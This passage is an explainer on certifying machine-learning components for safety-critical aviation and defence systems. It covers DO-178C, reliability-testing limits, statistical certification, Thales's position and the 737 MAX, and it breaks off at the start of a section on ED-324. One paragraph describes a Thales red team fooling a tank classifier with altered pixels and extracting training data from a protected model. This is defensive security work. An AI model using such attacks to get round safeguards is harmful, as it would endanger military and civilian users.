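# Certification of AI systems for safety-critical defence and infrastructure uses

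## What certification is, and why machine learning is hard to certify

Certification is a formal finding, by an authorised body independent of the developer, that a product meets stated requirements. Governments require it for many critical systems, meaning those whose failure can cause death, serious injury, or severe material or environmental damage. Airliners are the usual example, but railway signalling and medical devices have their own forms of certification. The practice began with machinery and later expanded to include software that people write line by line.

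Machine learning produces software differently. A developer picks a model, often a neural network with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), and an algorithm tunes the weights until the model makes few errors on example data. Defence and infrastructure contractors want to use such models to recognise obstacles, fly aircraft and supervise industrial plant. No agreed standard yet specifies what requirements a model must meet before lives depend on it, or who decides whether it has met them.

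Part of the difficulty is older than machine learning and applies to all software, because no practical amount of testing can show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. Aviation works around this for ordinary software by examining how people built it. Machine learning adds a new difficulty, because most of that examination reveals very little about a trained network.

### Law, standards and approvals

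Civil aviation has the most developed arrangement, so it shows most clearly who does what. Section 25.1309 of the American airworthiness rules is law, issued by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) under authority from Congress. It requires that any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable" and never follow from a single fault. The rule does not specify how to prove this. The FAA's guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable method and states that it is not legally binding. Engineers call a method that a regulator accepts a "means of compliance".

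A standard is a published document of requirements or methods. Industry bodies write most standards, which are binding only when a law, regulator or contract requires them. The American body RTCA published DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the equivalent ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as a means of compliance, though not the only one. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), from the European regulator EASA, also lets an applicant propose another method, provided that it keeps the software equally safe and EASA approves it. As Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, a project normally starts with the applicable rules, and the applicant then proposes how to satisfy them. A company could therefore propose its own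 method for machine learning to either regulator, but it would have little precedent to support its case.

Qualification is a demonstration, usually to the customer, that a product meets its specification. The maker of a flight computer qualifies it by showing the aircraft builder that it survives the heat and vibration specified in the contract. Certification comes from the state. The FAA issues a type certificate for the design of a whole aircraft, engine or propeller, and assesses the software as part of that product. Before an airline can carry paying passengers in the aircraft, it also needs an operating approval from the FAA, which covers crews, maintenance and procedures. In defence, a single ministry may write the specification, buy the product and authorise its use, and qualification often replaces the certification that civil law would require. The product may therefore not have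 had the independent review that an airliner gets.

In European product law, conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements. Depending on the product, either the maker or an outside body carries it out. A harmonised standard is a European standard that, once cited in the EU's Official Journal, gives products following it a presumption of legal compliance.

Apart from the operating approval, all of these concern a product. A company can also obtain a certificate for the way it runs itself. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", which covers policies, named responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, and internal audits. A certification body, usually a private firm, audits the company and issues the certificate. The auditors check that the company has a procedure for assessing, say,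 the risk of missed detections and that staff follow it, but they do not measure how often a particular detector misses anything. A firm can therefore truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while selling a network that no authority has approved for landing an aircraft. A buyer who reads "certified AI" in a brochure should ask whether the certificate covers the product or the company's management system.

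Some industries use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. It breaks a claim such as "the vehicle stops for people in the depot" into smaller claims and attaches tests, analyses or service records to each. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, gives the example of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. Safety cases are attractive for machine learning because they can hold any sort of evidence. However, somebody competent must judge whether the argument is sound, which is harder than checking that every document on a list exists.

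### Assurance levels and the one-in-a-billion figure

Assurance is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence in a system. In aviation, engineers list the ways each function can fail and judge how severe the consequences would be. The severity determines how rare the failure must be and which assurance level, from A (strictest) to E, the function's software must meet.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Target for the condition, per flight hour | Software level |
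|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less (no calculation required) | D |
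| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E |

"Failure" here includes malfunction and unintended function as well as loss of function, and Rushby notes that the first two are often worse. For example, a pilot can see that an altimeter is blank but gets no warning when it shows the wrong altitude. Neural networks also tend to fail without warning, because a typical network returns an answer for any input, including inputs that resemble nothing in its training data.

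The FAA traces the figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour to British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The figure is a convention for dividing up the allowable risk, and the FAA keeps it because aircraft built under it have proved acceptably safe in service. The agency also warns against relying on the number alone, because a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not show compliance if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

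Failure-rate targets suit a pump or a relay, because engineers can measure how often it fails on a bench. Software fails when an input exposes a mistake made during development, not because it wears out. *Introduction to DO-178C*, published by Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, says there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. The FAA's guidance therefore uses development assurance, which is systematic work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

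DO-178C prescribes a process and does not assign software a failure rate. A developer can meet every objective in it without estimating how often the code will fail. Summaries often obscure this. For example, a Rapita Systems table of the levels lists 10⁻⁹ beside level A, but that number applies to the failure condition in the aircraft. The levels differ in the work they require. Level A has 71 objectives, level B 69 and level C 62. The number of objectives that someone other than the original developer must verify falls more steeply, from 33 at level A to 21 at level B and 8 at level C.

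### What DO-178C relies on, and what a trained network does to it

A written requirement for a simple function coded by hand might be that a horn sounds if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down. A programmer turns this into a few lines of code, and reviewers link each line back to the requirement. Testers derive tests from the requirement and measure how much of the code those tests run. At level C, they must run every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways. At level A, they must also show that each condition, the height and the gear, can change the outcome by itself.

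The links and the measurements catch different mistakes. A line that traces to no requirement may do something that nobody asked for, so the developer has to justify it or take it out. A line that no test has reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or dead code. Together they let an engineer argue that the program does what the requirements ask and nothing else. The record of this method is good. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the standard. (The claim is narrower than it sounds. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 the flight-control software did what its requirements asked, and the requirements were wrong.)

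If the horn is replaced with a network that finds the runway in a camera image, someone can still write a requirement for the whole aircraft, perhaps that the system must locate the runway from three miles out in daylight. But DO-178C also calls for requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from without further information. Nobody knows how to write those for pixels, and if someone did, there would be little need for machine learning. The National Academies committee says the specification for a learned component is in effect its set of training examples. Such a specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect every combination of sensor readings.

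Tracing code to requirements works no better. The short program that runs the network repeatedly multiplies tables of numbers, adds, and applies a simple function, and every line traces to a requirement to do that arithmetic. But the behaviour that matters depends on the weights, and no single weight exists because of a requirement that an engineer wrote. A reviewer who looks at a weight of 0.0173 in the fortieth layer cannot tell which requirement it serves, or whether it contributes to behaviour that nobody intended.

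In many neural networks, processing a single image executes every line of the program. One photograph of a runway can therefore achieve complete statement coverage, while the tester learns almost nothing about how the network performs in fog, snow or dusk. Researchers have tried counting the on-and-off patterns of a network's units as though they were branches, but 300 such units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, far too many for any test suite to cover.

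More fundamentally, it is harder to generalise from tests of a neural network than from tests of written code. With written code, an engineer can usually argue that inputs which take the same path through the program get the same treatment, so a handful of tests can stand for millions of cases. The corresponding assumption for a network is smoothness, meaning that similar inputs should get similar outputs, but this assumption often fails. The National Academies study reproduces a well-known case in which a change to a photograph of a school bus, too small for a person to see, made an image classifier label it an ostrich.

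DO-178C's methods still apply to the code that loads a machine learning model's weights, does the arithmetic and delivers the result on time, but they don't examine the learned function itself. The draft aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 aims to fill this gap with learning assurance, meaning evidence that the data, training and resulting model are fit for the intended function.

### How far testing can go

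If inspection of the process yields so little, a developer might hope simply to test the finished network for long enough. The arithmetic is short. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−pT). A tester who has seen no failures and wants to rule out a rate of p or worse, at confidence 1 − a, needs that chance to be no larger than a:

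e^(−pT) ≤ a, and therefore T ≥ ln(1/a) / p

At 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and ln(1/a) is almost exactly 3, so showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion test hours. One system would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand running continuously would need 340. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour takes about 300,000 hours, which a hundred test rigs could complete in four months. A single failure during testing raises the requirement from about 3/p to about 4.7/p, assuming the developer leaves the fault in place. If the developer repairs it, the result is strictly a new system, and its test hours start again from zero.

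The formula is also optimistic. It treats the failure rate as constant, which will not hold if the seasons change or a lens ages. The tests must resemble use, with the same mix of weather, places and rare events. Someone must also be able to tell when the system has failed, which for a network that reads camera images means knowing the right answer for each image.

Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot practically demonstrate the reliability such software needs. Their example requires a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's target. At that rate, observing even one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with ten thousand copies.

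Most of their paper examines possible ways around this. One is to remove bugs, watch the failure rate fall, and extrapolate. They tried it on published data from a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.001 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the twenty-third alone would take 340,000 years. Another is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson had 27 versions written and ran each on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Nobody can measure coincident failures at the rates that matter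 without running the original, impossible test. The same worry applies to committees of neural networks, which may well share training data and so fail on the same inputs.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, a little over a year of testing is enough. The exception doesn't apply to a flight-control computer, which takes ten or more inputs a second. Simulators can also speed up the testing of a network, but the simulated hours count only to the extent that the simulation matches the real world. The National Academies committee lists a mismatch between the two among the standard causes of failure after deployment.

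The same difficulty arises outside aviation. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, grades them by safety integrity level from 1 to 4 (strictest). *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that this standard also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate the very highest reliability through statistical testing.

A learned component does not have to meet the whole safety target alone, though. In a worked example from the FAA, a part that fails once in a million hours is good enough if catastrophe also requires a second, hidden fault that is present no more than a thousandth of the time, since 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹. Designers hope to use neural networks in a similar way with runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted monitor checks the network and switches to a safe backup when needed. The probabilities can be multiplied like this only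 if the two faults are independent, and they may not be, since fog, for example, could impair both the network and the monitor.

### A proposal for statistical certification

Levy and Perl, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want to base certification on statistical testing. They object that laws such as the EU AI Act require acceptable risk without quantifying it. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it must hold. A tester without access to the weights would then measure whether the system meets it.

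The measuring tool, RoMA, already existed. It starts with an input that the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and generates many random variations of it within the stated range, such as glare, sensor noise or scratches on the lens. For each variation, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, or do so after a standard transformation, RoMA fits the curve and calculates how much of it lies beyond the point of error. A companion tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many photographs, averages the results, and uses a general theorem (Hoeffding's inequality) to bound how far that average may be from the true one.

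Levy and Perl's proposal is valuable because it separates the decision about how much risk to accept from the testing. That decision is political, and they would have somebody make it in public before the test. Today a developer may make it silently by choosing a threshold. The certificate would also be falsifiable, since anyone could repeat the test against the same two numbers.

The statistics are less convincing at the failure rates aviation requires. Fitting a curve lets the tool estimate the probability of failures too rare to have appeared in the sample, apparently without needing the 3 billion hours. But a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, and a few thousand samples cannot show that the curve still fits that far out. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs to estimate an average to within 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence,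 compared with a feasible 23,000 for a margin of one in a hundred.

The published checks of RoMA used cases where the true answer could be computed. On small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer in under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. On a language model facing typing errors, it estimated 94.44% against a true 94.61%. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but still more than a million times coarser than 10⁻⁹. The language model's scores also failed the test for a bell curve, and Levy and Perl accept that the method gives no formal guarantee when that happens. Their emergency braking example adopts the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but it only illustrates the procedure and does not certify a real product. The method also does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the stated range, and a military user would have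 to consider both.

### What the National Academies found missing

The National Academies committee's highest-ranked finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and barely talk to each other. Safety engineers start with a list of harms and ask how likely each one is, while machine-learning researchers mostly try to raise average accuracy across as many settings as possible. The committee notes that a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, is considered excellent in machine learning, whereas safety engineers expect failure rates below 10⁻⁹ from critical subsystems. The comparison is rough, since one figure counts errors per photograph and not every misread photograph endangers anyone, but the gap is still wide after allowing for this. The committee thinks closing the gap by statistical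 learning alone is essentially impossible. The rest of the system therefore has to be designed to handle mistakes, for example by slowing a vehicle down when it cannot yet tell what is ahead.

Many of the gaps the committee identifies concern data. If examples take the place of a specification, engineers need a way to state how many examples a component requires and how they must vary, such as in lighting, weather, and the size and speed of other vehicles. The natural basis for these requirements is the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work and for which its makers have tested it. The committee suggests dividing that domain into a catalogue of scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each. Ordinary training instead gives up accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones, although in safety work the rare cases are often the fatal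 ones. A separate team should collect its own data for verification so that it does not repeat the developers' oversights.

Learned components also need to give accurate estimates of their own uncertainty. When a component gives a 99% chance that a pedestrian is heading for one of three places, it should be correct in 99 out of 100 such cases. Testers also need ways to find out whether a network is getting correct answers for the wrong reasons. The committee cites a classifier that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. A test set full of bears in snow would not have exposed this flaw.

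The committee acknowledges a gap that better engineering before deployment cannot close. A safe system should detect when it has left its operational design domain or met something new. The detector that does this is often a learned component too, with errors of its own, and engineers can test it only on novelties they have already thought of. Nobody can check before the system enters service whether those resemble the novelties it will meet. The study offers a research agenda for these problems but no pass mark, and a regulator could not use it as a means of compliance.

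The committee recommends that developers of systems for open environments, such as public roads, keep collecting unfamiliar cases and retraining the network on them. This conflicts with existing practice, in which a type certificate attaches to a fixed design. When a developer changes certified software, the FAA expects an analysis of what the change affects and new verification to match. With written code, that analysis can often stop at the modules the change touches, but retraining can change every weight in a network at once.

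## Thales: a contractor's argument for certification

The conflict between fixed certificates and frequent retraining matters commercially to Thales, a French group that makes avionics, air traffic control systems, radars and military electronics. Many of its products already have to pass certification, and Thales wants to add machine learning to them and keep updating the models. Defence brings in just over half of its revenue and is its fastest-growing business, according to *France’s Thales ‘extensively’ ramps up production to meet a global boom* (Ang, 2026).

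Thales (2024) first made its case in a French position paper dated November 2024, and it posted an English version in July 2025. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, a white paper of January 2026, adds the engineering detail. Thales argues that systems that do serious harm when they fail already go through certification, but the existing norms do not fit AI. Developers therefore have to supply new kinds of evidence before anyone can qualify or certify a critical system that contains AI. Computer Weekly's *Thales* reports that the group's chief scientist, Marko Erman, told journalists in Singapore that trust in such AI must be proven and not just declared.

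Thales is more cautious about certification itself than this suggests. In the January paper, its engineers describe moving towards the "qualification, approval, and even certification" of a critical system. The "even" suggests they expect many systems to stop at qualification or approval, as military systems usually do.

### What Thales counts as critical

Thales defines a critical system in the usual way, by the harm its failure can do. It lists sectors that use such systems, including transport, medical devices, pharmaceuticals, energy, bank payments, security and defence.

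The definition and the list of sectors cover different systems. A definition by consequences applies to each function separately. Aviation uses it that way, so the flight controls and the seat-back screens on one aircraft get very different scrutiny. A list of sectors covers everything a sector buys. If all of defence is critical, a program that summarises staff reports needs the same evidence as one that flies a jet. Thales does not go that far. It says that engineers should judge criticality by the repercussions of failure, and it would delegate non-critical functions to AI fully and critical ones only in part. But readers of the paper could easily take the list as the scope of a future rule, and that scope matters a good deal to Thales's competitors.

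### Why existing norms need rethinking

Thales names three obstacles for engineers who want to put AI into critical systems. The conditions of use are hard to define when the input is an image or a sentence. Engineers also have to make the system robust even though attackers have new ways to exploit it, and they have to get repeatable results from algorithms that involve chance.

Developers cannot write the detailed requirements that DO-178C calls for because images are so hard to specify. Randomness is a lesser problem, since a trained network with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same image, apart from small rounding differences between chips. Randomness arises during training, where two runs produce different networks, and when a generative model picks its words at random.

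Thales adds deliberate attacks to the usual account. Failure-rate targets assume that dangerous inputs turn up by accident. If a classifier misreads one image in a million, but an enemy can find or make such an image and show it to the classifier every time, its failure rate in battle is close to one. A Thales team carries out attacks like this on AI models, including the company's own. The team altered pixels in a picture of a tank so that a leading recognition system took it for an ambulance, and some of its attacks worked on models from several vendors. In 2023 it won a challenge set by the French defence procurement agency, the DGA, by recovering training data from a model that was supposed to prevent this. A military customer's training data may be secret sensor recordings, which a model can leak even when it performs perfectly.

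According to the January paper, a wrong output may come from sabotage or from ordinary dust and glare, and the two can look the same from inside the system. Safety engineers and security engineers, who have traditionally worked to separate standards, would therefore need to share evidence.

Thales argues for new methods to certify machine learning, the more elaborate kinds of automated reasoning, and hybrids of the two. Its argument does not extend to simple rule-based systems, in which experts write the rules by hand. These have already passed under existing standards, for example in predictive maintenance.

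### Four conditions before qualification

According to Thales, a critical AI system needs validity, explainability, security and responsibility before it can move towards qualification or certification. Its specialists Genet, Roger and Engel (2026) later repeated these four requirements in *L'Intelligence Artificielle de confiance*. *Trustworthy AI*, an article on the company's website, explains them for a general reader.

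A system is valid if it does all of its intended job, and nothing else, under the intended conditions. Validity has to come before certification because nobody can check a system against unstated requirements. Thales insists that engineers can establish validity only for a described operating domain. For example, a detector validated over European farmland is not valid over desert until someone tests it there.

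Security is the ability to withstand faults, cyberattacks and manipulation. Test results describe the system as tested, and they lose their value if someone can later corrupt the model or choose its inputs.

Explainability lets people understand a result and trace what led to it. Thales wants this partly so developers can check whether the system works for the right reasons, and partly for investigators. Its engineers also distinguish explaining from persuading. An early version of ChatGPT, asked whether an elephant's egg or a whale's egg is heavier, chose the elephant's and gave a well-constructed argument for it. An explanation is evidence only if it describes what produced the answer, and fluent writing is not a reliable sign that it does.

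Responsibility covers compliance with law and ethics, and a clear division of duties between people and machines. When a system only advises, Thales holds the human fully responsible for the action. It accepts that a system cannot always leave the decision to a human. For example, a car has no time to ask its passenger before an emergency stop.

Validity and security are convincing prerequisites for certification, but explainability is more doubtful as a universal one. If a fixed network had a small enough input range for mathematicians to prove that it never gives a dangerous command, a certifier could reasonably accept the proof without knowing why each weight has its value. The case for explanations is much stronger for a camera-based detector, where no such proof is feasible. Bench tests of a product cannot establish responsibility, because most of it concerns the organisation and the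 user.

The larger gap is that none of the four has a pass mark. In the January paper, Thales concedes that trustworthiness has no units and that, strictly speaking, nobody can measure it. Its engineers propose scoring attributes such as accuracy and reliability separately, then combining the scores according to the context. That is a sensible way to compare two designs, but it leaves certifiers with the hard question of how much robustness makes up for a given lack of explainability, or whether anything can.

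Thales's preferred technical route to meeting the conditions is hybrid AI, which combines learning from data with physics or written logic. One of its examples is the physics-informed neural network. Ordinary training reduces a single quantity, the error on example data. Training of this kind typically reduces a sum:

total error = error on the data + λ × violation of the physical equation

The number λ sets how heavily a violation counts. With this penalty, a network that predicts airflow, for example, learns to favour answers consistent with the equations of fluid motion, which helps when data is scarce. The penalty makes violations smaller and rarer in training but does not rule them out on new inputs, so a certifier would still need a proof or a monitor.

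### The adaptability scale

People discussing risk in AI weapons and vehicles usually grade autonomy, meaning how much a machine does without a person. Thales borrows an autonomy scale from the car industry and adds a second scale for how much a system can change once in service. The table applies the second scale to an invented example, an aircraft pod that recognises enemy radar signals and picks one of twenty countermeasures, such as jamming or releasing chaff (clouds of metal strips).

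| Level | Thales's term | What can change in service | The pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No adaptability | Nothing. Outputs may be random, but the odds stay fixed | Always answers a given signal in the same way, or with the same odds |
| 1 | Deterministic learning | Which one of a known, finite set of outputs follows a given input | Learns to answer a certain signal with jamming instead of chaff |
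| 2 | Stochastic learning | The odds of each output in a known, finite set | Cuts its use of chaff against that signal from 70% to 40% |
| 3 | Evolution | The set of outputs, or the structure of the system itself | Devises a twenty-first countermeasure |

The scale describes only behaviour in operation, so a network whose weights are frozen after years of training counts as level 0.

Thales also distinguishes systems that adapt continuously while they operate from those that change only between periods of operation. This distinction matters more for certification than the level does. If a system changes only between periods of operation, engineers can test, validate and qualify the new version before it returns to service, and people keep control of how it evolves. Thales does not spell out the problem with continuous adaptation, which is that test evidence applies only to the version of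 the weights that was tested. Once a system has learned from its first hour of a mission, it no longer runs that version, and its new weights depend on whatever it encountered.

The rule that about 3/p failure-free hours are enough to exclude a failure rate of p applies only if the system stays the same during those hours. If the pod updates itself every hour, each version runs for at most one hour, which is enough to exclude only failure rates above three per hour. A level 3 system that changes only in the depot can therefore be easier to certify than a level 1 system that learns in flight.

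A system that cannot be retested might still be certifiable. Engineers could try to prove that every version the learning process might reach stays within safe limits. At levels 1 and 2 the possible outputs are fixed in advance, so engineers could ask whether each of the twenty countermeasures is tolerable in every situation. If all of them are, it matters less which one the pod learns to prefer. Few useful systems will meet that condition, because even an ordinary action such as turning left is dangerous when another aircraft is on the left. The alternative is runtime assurance, in which a fixed, certified monitor checks the learning system as it changes. In the January paper, Thales expects this kind of check to play a larger role as autonomy grows.

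Learning between missions is also less convenient than the position paper implies. In the January paper's example, an enemy covers its tanks with vegetation overnight, and a detector that worked the day before starts missing them. The army needs a new model within hours or days. Thales admits that following its full development process for every such update is "infeasible" because of time and cost. It asks industry to research faster methods with the authorities that approve systems. These methods would formalise the trade-off between safety and the mission, estimate the resulting risk, and report it to the appropriate authority, such as military command.

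This is a substantial and honest concession. Accepting a known risk is a legitimate military decision for a commander to make, but it is not certification, because the commander also wants the mission to succeed. Thales does not yet have a certification method for the uses where it most needs frequent updates.

Thales argues for a business model in which suppliers increasingly sell AI as a service, with continuous monitoring, retraining and redeployment, instead of as a finished product. This makes technical sense because models lose accuracy as conditions change, but it would also leave the customer dependent on the supplier for each new round of qualification.

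### What Patrice Caine asked of governments

Patrice Caine, Thales's chairman and chief executive, has made broader and less specific demands than the engineers. Digital Journal's *French defence group Thales calls on governments to regulate AI* (2026), an AFP story of 14 September, presents the company's appeal as a call for regulation. Technology shares were under pressure that day because several AI executives had backed calls to slow development.

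Deccan Chronicle's *Thales Chief Says Halting AI Tech Not The answer* (2026), a 7 October story from the Indian news agency PTI, reports that Caine rejected halting the use of AI and wanted it kept firmly under human control. He asked technology companies to build in technical safeguards and governments to set boundaries through a "proper framework". He thought warnings of catastrophe were useful for raising awareness, but hoped they would not come true.

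Caine's two appeals are for regulation in general and human control in particular, and neither demands certified AI. A proper framework could include certification, but a parliament could also set boundaries by banning certain uses and requiring a person to approve every strike, without having an independent body examine any product. The specific case for evidence before qualification or certification comes from Thales's technical papers.

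A claim that humans control a system also needs evidence. In Thales's article on trustworthy AI, Thomas Delavallade, who works on AI strategy at the company, discusses tools that help the electricity company EDF maintain nuclear plants. He warns that operators check a system's recommendations less and less as it performs well, and may no longer be able to take over if it errs. Requiring a human to approve each decision does not prevent this, so someone would have to test the operators and the machine together.

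Delavallade also points out that defence applications are not currently subject to the regulatory requirements that Thales builds into its designs (the EU AI Act excludes purely military systems). His example is the TALIOS targeting pod on the Rafale fighter, for which Thales keeps records of how the model reached a decision and which data trained it. Because Thales does this voluntarily, a competitor could decide not to keep such records.

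Other contractors ask for different things. Leonardo, the Italian defence group, favours threat-led assurance, which starts from what an adversary could do to a system. Airbus's chairman has called for binding international rules, which concern agreement between states more than the approval of products. Parsons, an American engineering and defence company, has agreed to help the US Army choose metrics and governance for AI, but advising one customer on how to judge what it buys is not the same as arguing that an independent body should certify military AI.

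### Who gains from strict rules

Thales would probably benefit from the rules it recommends. It has decades of experience with certified products, and it and Airbus co-chair WG-114, the EUROCAE working group drafting the civil aviation standard for machine learning. Thales also contributes to European standards bodies and to a French defence standards group under the DGA and the defence ministry's AI agency.

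Thales is also competing for military AI contracts. La Lettre's *Thales : Patrice Caine joue son va-tout pour capter les milliards* (2026) describes the group's loud campaign for Arcadia, a planned multibillion-euro AI command platform for the French general staff. Thales's rivals include Systematic and ChapsVision, and the armed forces want to open up the competition. BFM Bourse's *Thales présente son système de commandement militaire boosté à l'IA* reports that Thales also offers an AI-assisted command system to NATO and allied countries. Dassault Aviation (2025) announced a partnership with Thales on AI for air combat.

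Certification can favour established firms because much of its cost is fixed. A company needs trained staff, documented processes and test facilities however many units it sells. An established firm spreads that cost over many products, while a start-up may have to bear it before its first sale. If a standard also rewards the kind of paperwork that established firms already produce, the start-up has the added expense of learning to produce it. A broad definition of "critical" applies these costs to more products. A command platform such as Arcadia belongs to a sector on Thales's list, although many of its functions may carry little direct physical risk.

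A similar dispute is under way over general-purpose AI. franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reports that Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking regulation to stop competitors from catching up. In September, Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) reported that Mistral had accused some companies of using the moment to strengthen their market position. Mensch was criticising American AI laboratories, but the same argument applies to Thales.

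Thales's commercial motive does not make its argument wrong, though. The evidence problems it describes are real, and the National Academies committee, which does not sell avionics, found many of the same ones. Regulators from the FAA and EASA also take part in WG-114, and aviation authorities let applicants propose methods other than the published standard. Certification can also help new firms by giving cautious buyers a reason to trust an unfamiliar supplier. Whether it protects incumbents depends on its details. Thales keeps much less of an advantage if an authority grades individual functions, accepts any sound evidence and gives small firms access to shared test data.

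### The case for speed

The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has lent support to the complaint that certification is too slow. His AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 listed testing, evaluation and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding that officials should remove. He judged that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment.

Part of the case for speed comes from Thales itself. Its British chief executive, Phil Siveter, opened a company conference in London on 14 September 2026, the date of the AFP story about regulation. *Thales lays out tech strategy to ‘get ahead of the threat’* (Felstead, 2026) reports him saying that the coming decade's advantages will go to those who "adapt and deliver the fastest". He argued that cheap technology now threatens assets worth millions, and that software can change how well a weapon works within weeks. Siveter was attacking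 slow procurement and did not propose dropping safety evidence, but a certification process that takes years would also defeat his purpose.

The argument is strongest where delay can kill people. If a new detector would spot incoming drones that the old one misses, each month of extra testing leaves soldiers exposed, and a fair assessment has to include those soldiers as well as the people a faulty detector might kill. The argument is much weaker for software that flies a large aircraft over a city, where the people at risk gain little from early delivery and did not agree to take part in a trial. This difference is another reason to grade functions instead of sectors.

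### What the 737 MAX shows about certification

Certification can also fail to catch a dangerous design, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added a software function, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air with only one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, which crashed, killing 346 people in total.

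The faulty requirements went back to the safety assessment. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. That rating carries a much looser target than "catastrophic" and escapes the ban on single faults, so on paper one sensor was enough. Because the rating was wrong, every later step could be carried out correctly and still produce requirements that were too weak. America's National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of the assumption about pilots had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off in the cockpit.

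The checking had also become less independent. The FAA authorises employees of large manufacturers to make many compliance findings on its behalf, and it had delegated much of the MAX work to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had not known of the change.

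Both weaknesses could be worse with machine learning. A regulator with few specialists in neural networks will be tempted to delegate more to the companies that have them. And a developer can build a wrong assumption into the choice of training data, where a reviewer is less likely to notice it than in a written requirement. In its January paper, Thales sensibly advises that if engineers use an AI tool to write requirements, a person or a different kind of tool should validate them, so that the same flaw does not affect both steps. The same reasoning applies to a company that writes its own requirements and then approves them on the state's behalf.

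Defenders of certification can answer that the system corrected itself, at least in part. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA kept it grounded until November 2020. Boeing redesigned the flight-control function so that it compares two sensors, activates once for each event and leaves pilots enough control to override it. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which obliges manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such functions, requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with them. However, an expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's arrangements still left room for retaliation against those employees.

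Skipping certification would not have removed any of the errors in MCAS, and it would have made them harder to find and act on. Investigators could identify the wrong severity rating because the rules required Boeing to record it. The grounding was effective because airlines may not fly an aircraft type without the authorities' permission. A military that fields an uncertified model and updates it every week may have no written record of its developers' assumptions and no independent official with the power to withdraw it. It could create both without adopting the whole civil process, by requiring a short hazard assessment for each update and giving somebody outside the programme the authority to stop the model's use.

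## ED-324/ARP6983: the civil aviation standard for machine learning

Thales sets out conditions for certifying a learned component but no pass mark. Civil aviation has come closer to agreeing what evidence is enough. EUROCAE will publish the sector's draft standard as ED-324, and SAE International, an American engineering society, will publish the same text as ARP6983. DO-178C would still govern the code that runs a model, and the new standard would add objectives for learning assurance.

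### Who writes the standard

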